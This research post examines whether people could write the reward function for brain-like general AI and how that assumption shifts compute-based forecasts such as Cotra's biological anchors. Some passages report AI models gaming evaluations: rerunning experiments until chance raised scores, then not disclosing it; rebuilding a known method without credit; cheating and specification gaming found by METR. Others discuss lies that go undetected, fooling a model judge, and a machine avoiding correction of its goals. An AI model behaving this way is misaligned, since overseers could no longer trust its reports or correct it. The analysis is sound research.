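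Both calculations also leave out shortcuts such as short trials and candidates proposed by a language model. An estimate near 10^41 FLOP would be justified only if none of these shortcuts helped much and the search also involved large all-or-nothing steps, extreme noise, or the need to find a new learner along with the reward function.

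## Whether people could write the reward themselves

An outer search for the reward is necessary only if people can't write the reward themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes predicts that engineers will design a learner resembling the brain's cortex and ignore most of the inborn machinery that supplies a brain's rewards. He expects them to write their own reward instead, "starting with whatever is easy and obvious" and improving it by trial and error.

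### Engineers in evolution's place

The view Byrnes opposes has three parts. An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm. The outer process does most of the design work, so people can't tell how the result works. And the inner algorithm is then intelligent without further help from the outer process. Byrnes thinks AI development may well have two of these features but probably not all three. He compares the genome to source code, which leaves out evolution because engineers take its place. A commenter suggested that the AI industry itself plays the role of evolution, as researchers copy the better programs and abandon the worse ones over thousands of days. That seems fair, although in this search people propose the changes and work out why they succeed.

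His first argument is historical. Besides aircraft, he mentions walking robots and artificial photosynthesis, where researchers use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in one spot. He also says people invented every well-known learning algorithm. One commenter replied that other kinds of engineering are a poor guide because machine learning, unlike them, already relies on enormous automated searches. Byrnes conceded that such precedents "only go so far".

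Another commenter pointed to a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Byrnes answered that the search had chosen only one formula, of at most 104 bits, for what were probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that known algorithms were among the candidates. This is a good answer for that project, but it doesn't apply to DeepMind's DiscoRL, whose learning rule started out almost random. The historical record is therefore less one-sided than it was in 2021, at least for learning algorithms, though DiscoRL's search didn't change the rewards.

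Byrnes's rule of thumb for when automated search is worthwhile counts against using it for learning algorithms, because they take a lot of compute to run and are fairly simple. He guesses that specifying which regions of the cortex predict what, and with which settings, would take hundreds or a few thousand bits. Engineers could get these bits from anatomy, a small automated search, or thinking about what layout would make sense.

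A reward function could be much longer than that and still be easy to type. A thousand bits is 125 characters of code, and even the thousand lines that Patel imagined would be short for commercial software. The difficulty is knowing what to write. Programmers manage long programs by testing each part separately, but a reward for listening to speech may have no visible effect until the learner has been listening for months.

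Slow feedback also underlies Byrnes's third argument, that an outer search with month-long lifetimes gets only dozens of bits of information. Engineers face the same delay, but they learn more from each run than which candidate scored best. They can look at what the system learned, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and check it with small experiments. Ma and colleagues saw a similar benefit when GPT-4 received detailed training records along with the scores.

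Engineers could also save time by carrying a system's knowledge over from one version to the next. Byrnes thinks this works only if people designed the part that stores the knowledge. Otherwise, they would struggle to tell which parts of the network are knowledge and which are the learning algorithm. It is easier to change the reward and keep the knowledge, because the reward is usually separate code. But testing a reward on an experienced learner doesn't show whether it can get an inexperienced one started, which Byrnes sees as the main purpose of curiosity.

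Byrnes's last argument is about speed. A search restricted to one type of neural network might find an algorithm that needs to sort a list or store data, which the network would have to imitate with matrix multiplications. Engineers who understood the algorithm could use ordinary sorting code and the chip's own memory instead. Byrnes expects the network to run many orders of magnitude slower than the engineers' version, while a commenter expected a slowdown of well under tenfold, and nobody in the exchange measured it. The argument applies mainly to learning algorithms, since a hand-written reward usually accounts for little of the computation.

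### Where evolution spent its effort

Pope reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* by counting learning steps. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then

2 × 20 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Evolution makes one small adjustment to the genome in that time. Developers have no reason to work like this. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some aspects of the model's performance from runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final run.

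Pope calculates that human culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do even if each generation passed on only one ten-thousandth of what it learned. Byrnes adds that culture was hard to start, because early humans had little reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared. A machine can avoid this problem by learning from what people have already written. Some of the time evolution took may therefore reflect the difficulty of starting culture, not of finding a good set of drives.

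Pope was arguing about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, and his count doesn't settle whether people can write the reward. Using more computation in each lifetime may not make up for the lack of a necessary reward. It wouldn't have done so for the simulated bird in Sorg and colleagues' work.

### A trained model that goes on learning

Byrnes says the weakest part of his case is that training might produce a model that starts with broad knowledge and can keep extending it, using learning methods that nobody designed. Gradient descent would then have done what evolution did, and the comparison between the two, which he rejects, would be fair.

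He gives two reasons for doubt. First, a model trained to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from learning to learn. Evolution didn't have this problem because a genome is too small to hold the knowledge. Second, the core problem would have to be solved twice. The training procedure has to build up knowledge in the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the finished network has to build up more knowledge without changing those weights.

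Commenters replied that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could already pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. One asked why a model couldn't keep what it learned in an external memory. Byrnes answered with the example of someone who takes a job repairing bicycles. They gradually learn thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks, sounds and feels to the rider, and the right one comes to mind when needed. He expects a model's notes to become harder to use as they accumulate, because nothing organises them in this way.

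Events since 2021 have somewhat weakened Byrnes's position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Work of that length involves finding things out and building on them, but it is still much shorter than months in a new job, the case Byrnes cares about.

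If he is wrong about this, the argument for a compute-intensive search for rewards becomes weaker, because gradient descent would have found the learning method within a single lifetime, under an objective as short as next-word prediction and without any outer search over rewards.

### How hard the short list would be

If Byrnes is right, engineers must build a brain-like learner along with the few drives it requires. He thinks the drives on his tentative list might be easy to write, so a couple of tries might be enough. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have studied curiosity for years, and a drive to attend to speech needs only a reasonably accurate speech classifier, which is trivial to build with current tools.

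He also says it might be extremely hard. He doesn't know what belongs on the list and may have left things out. He admits that one of its three entries, the signals that help set up the learner, is vague. That entry also depends on an architecture that nobody has finished designing, and without the learner, nobody can test a candidate list.

Having the learner wouldn't remove the difficulty either. If a new machine spent three months learning almost nothing, its engineers would have to work out whether the fault was in the learner, the reward, the environment or an ordinary programming error. A person can guess far better than a blind search, but a couple of tries would be enough only if the other parts already worked well. Byrnes's wide uncertainty therefore seems right, but it counts against the premise that people cannot write the reward, since nobody has shown that they can't.

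### AI systems as designers

AI could also design the reward. GPT-4 was already writing good rewards for simulated robots in 2023, but the tasks were known and each had a score. Inventing a training method for general intelligence would be much more open-ended.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested something closer to it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models had to invent a technique for the later stages of a language model's training, when developers use methods such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

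OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times. The method also seems to copy earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up.

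Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they had less to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, so the models also had trouble implementing a known idea. This evidence covers only one technique and a handful of models. A model that fails to rediscover one advance might find a different one, although the test would have given credit for any method that worked equally well.

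R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which judgement was also the main weakness. Agents got the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and $3,000. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The papers' authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, and both grades meant rejection. The agents had kept pursuing unpromising directions after their own review tools flagged problems with the work, and each had spent less than half the money.

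Agents do much better when the goal is a number they can measure quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 processor-hours to choose the mixture of data for training a small model that handles images and text. The learner and the test stayed fixed. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that people had reached after more than 200,000 processor-hours. This resembles the search for a reward in that the agent adjusted what a fixed learner learned from, and each trial was a training run. The result suggests that an intelligent proposer can use far fewer trials than people expect, provided that short runs give a clear score.

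The most recent reports from AI companies show agents starting to contribute ideas. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) covers what OpenAI's researchers said about two of its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited people with every central idea in pretraining. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said that an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, the stage that includes most reward design, still credited people with all the ideas they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

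METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews the published experiments and finds that systems can sometimes improve the way they improve themselves, but that this does not yet reliably accelerate their progress.

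On this evidence, AI systems can already do much of the programming and testing needed to design a reward, while people still supply most of the judgement. That division of work is changing within months. A plan that assumes people must either write the reward unaided or run a blind search is already out of date.

### Capability and the intended goals

A reward that makes a machine capable may also give it goals that its makers don't want. Byrnes therefore divides the possible contents of a reward function into three groups: the short list of drives that intelligence requires; all other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt, hunger and the fear of spiders (Category B); and anything that no human has (Category C).

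His example of Category C is a reward for increasing a bank balance. He thinks almost any machine-learning researcher would write this reward if told to build a money-making machine, and that it would work for a while. The machine would learn about customers, prices and contracts because these help it earn money. Once it was competent enough, it would also discover that it could increase the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website, so the reward that made it capable would also cause the failure.

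Silver and colleagues' squirrel would need much the same abilities under many different rewards. Many rewards would therefore work for designers who want capability, and a short one may well be among them. Far fewer would work if the designers want the system to have particular goals, and a small error in the reward can then matter a great deal.

People also find it harder to notice an error in a reward function than a missing ability such as planning, which a test would reveal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a rule that punishes lying with one that punishes getting caught lying. The rules sound very different but are the same in practice, because the reward function can respond only to lies that it detects.

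To put numbers on this, suppose that a lie gains an agent 1 point and costs it 10 if its supervisor notices, which happens with probability q. The expected gain is

1 − 10q

Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each lie and loses 10 if the supervisor notices it. If the supervisor notices half of all lies, the average lie loses the agent 4 points, and the punishment seems to work. But any lie with less than a 10% chance of discovery still raises the agent's expected score, and an agent that learns to recognise such lies will go on telling them. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to 1%, but no finite penalty deters a lie that the agent knows nobody can check.

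*Reward Function Design*, a companion essay by Byrnes, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks human social drives also respond to what a person is thinking, so someone can feel pride or shame when nobody is watching. Such a reward for a machine would have to detect thoughts that form only as the machine learns. The existence of compassionate people shows that some reward can produce concern for others, but we don't know how long its code is or whether it would work in a machine.

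Even a correct reward might not be enough. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate can be wrong about situations the agent has never encountered. Byrnes's example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The drug would produce a high inborn reward, but the person's learned estimate of it is low, so they never take it and the reward never corrects the estimate. This is good for the person, but it would be a problem for a programmer if a machine avoided having its goals corrected in the same way.

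An outer search would not solve this problem, because it needs a score, and a score based on behaviour has the same blind spot as the reward. Byrnes also expects that every reward in any search space people could set up today would produce a machine indifferent to human welfare.

### Naming a concept the model already has

The opposing view is that the reward for good goals could be short, because a trained model already has concepts such as honesty and consent. A few words can refer to these concepts, as they do in the written principles that developers give to models that act as judges. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that pretraining gives a language model a wide range of possible behaviour and that reinforcement learning selects from it. On this view, the reward only has to pick out honest behaviour that the model can already produce, so it doesn't have to define honesty.

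Byrnes has sketched something similar, a machine that scores each plan by how well it matches the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it matches "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores. If the learner understands both phrases, this takes a few lines of code. The second phrase has to apply to the whole plan, because a machine that checked only the outcome could take control away from people and give it back later. Byrnes presents the sketch as a stripped-down proposal, not a solution.

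Everyday use gives this view some support. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would choose the company's newest internal model over a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. They would be unlikely to choose it if it routinely ignored what they wanted. Byrnes replies that today's language models get most of their behaviour from imitating people, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about a machine that learns mainly from reward.

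Current models also provide evidence of failure. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimated that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports in its title that Claude Fable 5 led both at speeding up the training of an image classifier and at exploiting the rules of the task.

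In the transcripts from Epoch AI's test, both models recognised that repeating their runs would falsely inflate the results, and they did it anyway. They had the concept of an honest result, so a longer definition of honesty would probably not have helped. Their training had not made them act on the concept. Byrnes makes the same distinction about people when he says that a sociopath can answer questions about honour correctly without caring about it.

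Designers may therefore be able to describe the goals they want with a short reference to a concept, but they would still need a way to make a learner adopt those goals. This could be harder with a more capable learner. Byrnes argues that a resourceful person who was paid to get high marks from a language-model judge, and had years to practise, would eventually find ways to fool it. Training a machine hard to win a judge's approval creates the same incentive. Stopping the training early is also risky, because the machine may keep whatever rough version of the goal it had learned by then.

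## How the assumptions change forecasts

To turn a computing requirement into a date, a forecaster has to estimate when somebody could pay for that much computing. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which covers transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI isn't quite the same as general intelligence, but a machine that could do nearly any intellectual job would probably qualify.

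### From computation to a date

Cotra compares two quantities for each future year. One is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model, which falls as researchers improve their algorithms. The other is the number that the largest project could buy:

affordable FLOP = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on one training run

According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit. She also assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3% a year.

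Suppose a model would have needed 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's inputs for 2045 then work out as follows:

- A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. After eight halvings of the price, it buys about 10^20.
- One percent of the American economy is about $440 billion, so the largest project can buy 4.4 × 10^31 FLOP.
- Better algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000, the most she allows in this case, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

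The project can therefore only just afford the model in 2045. Cotra repeated the calculation for a wide range of requirements, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. She got about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra's range of requirements combines six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity.

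| Anchor | Typical FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 to 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

These are the weights in Cotra's own report. Epoch AI's summary swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon figures.

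The neural-network anchors assume a model somewhat larger than the brain, built much like the networks of 2020. Its training takes

training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the computation for each second of experience, N is the number of training examples, and H is the "effective horizon length". H measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. If F is 10^16 and N is 3 × 10^13, a horizon of 30 seconds gives about 10^31 FLOP and a horizon of one year gives about 10^37. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

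The reward affects the forecast mainly through H. H is long if a learner gets a single result at the end of a year-long project. A proxy reward that reliably scored each hour's work would shorten it, and Cotra lists proxy rewards among her reasons for taking short horizons seriously. A more detailed reward can therefore bring the forecast date forward if people can write it, and it delays the date only if finding it takes a search that uses a lot of compute.

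A forecaster should favour the lifetime anchor if they think a short reward is enough, given a learner as good as the brain, or if they think the reward is complicated but expect people to write it. They should favour the short-horizon anchor if they expect today's networks to succeed with a short objective and frequent feedback. The medium-horizon anchor suits a short reward that arrives only after hours or days of work.

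The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors are closer to the view that an outer search is necessary. Cotra says all three assume that training must produce some critical ability that evolution selected for, such as learning quickly from few examples. She gives them 35% of the weight in total. But they match the view only loosely, because learning quickly is a property of the learner, and none of her hypotheses describes a search for a reward with the learner held fixed.

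The genome anchor comes closest to a version of evolution that needs little compute. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, trained with gradients, which is far more efficient than natural selection. Cotra was sceptical because the same reasoning gave too low an estimate for mice. A model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, trained on one hour-long example for each byte of the mouse genome, would have cost only about $2.25 million to train. She thought such a model should be able to learn a new video game quickly, yet nobody had built one.

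### Byrnes on the lifetime anchor

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, partly because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. At that price per FLOP, the 10^24 FLOP of one human lifetime would cost about $10 million, and many companies could have paid about $1 billion if they had expected the returns from a transformative model.

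Byrnes thinks this anchor deserves much more weight under four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which is a learning algorithm.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
3. People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
4. Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

He doesn't fully believe these assumptions and argues only for what follows from them. If the assumptions are true, the lack of a transformative model in 2020 is no evidence against the anchor, because companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The enormous amount of data that neural networks need is also poor evidence about a different kind of learner. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, but a brain-like learner should need about as much experience as a brain does.

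The two also disagree about Cotra's factor of 1,000, which she says she chose somewhat arbitrarily. Byrnes objects that it counts the inefficiency of human inventions twice, which is easiest to see with electricity. If a computer does 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, running a brain's 10^15 FLOP per second takes 200 kilowatts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 would give 200 megawatts for a task the hardware can do with 200 kilowatts.

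That answers the efficiency point well, but Cotra had another reason for the factor. Babies may be born with helpful knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like, and researchers may need some trial and error to give a machine the equivalent. The same could be true of inborn rewards. A factor of 1,000 would cover 1,000 lifetimes of such trials, about nine times as many as the ideal 100-bit search needed when it rejected bad candidates early.

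Byrnes puts the probability above 25% that, once researchers understand the algorithm, they would be less than ten years from training transformative systems on an industrial scale, for under $10 million each. He allows three to six years for building the software, chips and expertise, since deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to the language model GPT-2. Training would take less time. AlphaStar's hardware ran 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so it could run a lifetime's computation in 140 days if the new algorithm could be split across as many chips.

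He also expects to need only one or two full-length runs, plus many small experiments, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size just once. In doing so, he assumes that no large search is necessary. At $10 million a lifetime, 110 lifetimes would cost $1.1 billion, and the 10,240 lifetimes of the ideal search without early rejection would cost about $100 billion. The million lifetimes needed for a 10,000-bit reward would cost $10 trillion.

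A commenter asked Byrnes whether his third assumption meant that people could find the algorithm by thinking hard, rather than by brute-force search through designs too intricate to understand. Byrnes agreed, and said that if the learner were that intricate, developers would need an automated search through a huge space of possible algorithms, which would call for a different forecast. The winning algorithm might work quite unlike the brain, so the brain would be a worse guide to its computing needs. They were discussing the learner, but the same caveat applies to the reward, because being able to run a lifetime of training for $10 million helps only developers who already know what to reward.

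Another commenter complained that the argument depended mostly on the four assumptions, and that the fourth also required this route to succeed before any other. Byrnes agreed that his post didn't defend the assumptions. He added that the time one route takes is an upper limit on the time until general intelligence, since another route might reach it sooner.

### A timeline with current growth rates

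Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares the growth Cotra expected with measurements by Epoch AI. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each FLOP about three times as useful each year. Together these amount to 10.7-fold growth a year.

This makes it possible to count in 2020-equivalent FLOP, the amount of computation a project would have needed to get the same result with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. If the total grows by a factor of g each year, a requirement becomes affordable in

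year = 2020 + log(requirement / 10^23) / log(g)

At the current rate, reaching 10^28 FLOP takes 5 / 1.03, or about five years, which gives 2025. The table includes one human lifetime, the ideal searches for 100-bit and 10,000-bit rewards, and the evolution anchor.

| Growth per year | One lifetime (10^24) | 100-bit search (10^28) | 10,000-bit search (10^30) | Evolution (10^41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
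| 10.7-fold | 2021 | 2025 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 5-fold | 2021 | 2027 | 2030 | 2046 |
| 3.6-fold | 2022 | 2029 | 2033 | 2052 |
| 2-fold | 2023 | 2037 | 2043 | 2080 |

The 3.6-fold row may be the best one for reward searches. Epoch AI's figure for algorithmic progress comes from current AI systems, and a better way to train a language model may not reduce the computation needed for a brain-like lifetime. If it doesn't, only the growth in physical computation counts, and the two searches become feasible in 2029 and 2033.

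A tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by about one year if growth is 10.7-fold a year, and by more than three years if growth is twofold. Whether a search needs 1,000 or 10,000 lifetimes therefore matters little to the forecast while growth is fast.

The date for evolution is much less secure, because fast growth would have to last until 2037. The largest run that year would use about 5 × 10^32 physical FLOP. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives Cotra's later forecast that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025. If the price then halved every 2.5 years, the run would cost about $5 trillion, roughly 15 times Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the American economy. If growth instead slowed to twofold in 2030, 10^41 FLOP would become affordable in about 2056. The dates for the two reward searches in the top row wouldn't change, because both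 come before the slowdown.

A developer who can afford a search may still not have time to finish it. If each lifetime takes one month to run, a developer who could afford the 10,000-bit search in 2027 would still be running it in 2110, unless short trials or better first guesses reduced the number of rounds.

### Why the 2050s came out too late

Alexander thinks Cotra was right about a great deal, including the importance of computing power and the growth in spending on data centres, but her median forecast now looks about 20 years too late. He attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they have improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

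Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers find it easier to improve performance on a narrow test than on a broad, poorly defined goal. But later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain. Cotra had warned that this was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

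In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up AI research, and got a median of 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Crox's result supports Alexander's diagnosis, but it doesn't independently test the 2030 date, because Crox replaced measurable growth rates, while the computation needed for transformative AI is still a guess.

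Other inputs can move the answer just as far in the opposite direction. Hadshar put forecasts from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model without changing the anchors. The forecasters were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, rather than 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090. By 2023, however, the largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected for 2024.

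Changing the anchors makes less difference. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He also says the shortest horizon has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is how long training must wait for useful feedback. A model trained largely on next-word prediction can still complete tasks that take people an hour. If anything, the success of such models supports her short-horizon anchor.

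Some of Alexander's readers blamed the method more than the estimate of algorithmic progress. One suggested that a median in the 2050s had sounded respectable in 2020, and that Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep it if she had used a faster rate of progress. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022 through several other changes, which shows that the model allowed such adjustments. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, and that the rest of her inputs held up fairly well.

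Another critic argued that averaging several estimates helps only if the method behind them is sound. Averaging noisy measurements of one quantity reduces the noise, but the computation done by nematodes may be irrelevant to building an AI. In that case, two bad estimates cancelling out is no reason to trust the ones in the middle. I find this a strong objection to the exact median, but a weaker one to Holden Karnofsky's reading in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which treats the anchors as limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

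The same critic thought Alexander had underrated reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computation after training. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so it leaves out this gain. Yudkowsky had expected new methods to undermine her forecast, and the critic cited reasoning models as an example. Alexander considers them too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter partly defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training computation for long.

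Growth could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research, as Davidson's version of the model allows. Suppose algorithms improved tenfold a year from 2027, instead of threefold, while physical computation kept growing at its current rate. The evolution anchor would then become feasible in about 2034 instead of 2037, provided someone could pay for it.

### Forecasts now

Alexander puts most current forecasts of general intelligence between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says later dates come mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. The earlier forecasts usually extend trends in computation and in what language models can do. They hardly depend on the complexity of the reward, because they assume that developers will keep using short objectives, human text and trained judges. They would be wrong if these methods did not reach general intelligence and the missing part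 were a reward that nobody could write.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition had come first, since the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though they still played a central part. His date, like Crox's, depends on the reward only through the anchors. If an anchor were ten times too low, correcting it would delay his date by about a year at the current growth rate.

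Byrnes expects brain-like general intelligence in 5 to 25 years. His range depends mostly on when researchers will understand the brain's learning algorithm, which no one can predict from trends in computing. His forecast also depends on the reward function more than the other forecasts do, because he expects people to write the necessary drives themselves after a modest number of attempts. A search for 100 bits would fit within his range, but a search for 10,000 bits, at one month per lifetime and with no shortcuts, would end more than half a century after it.
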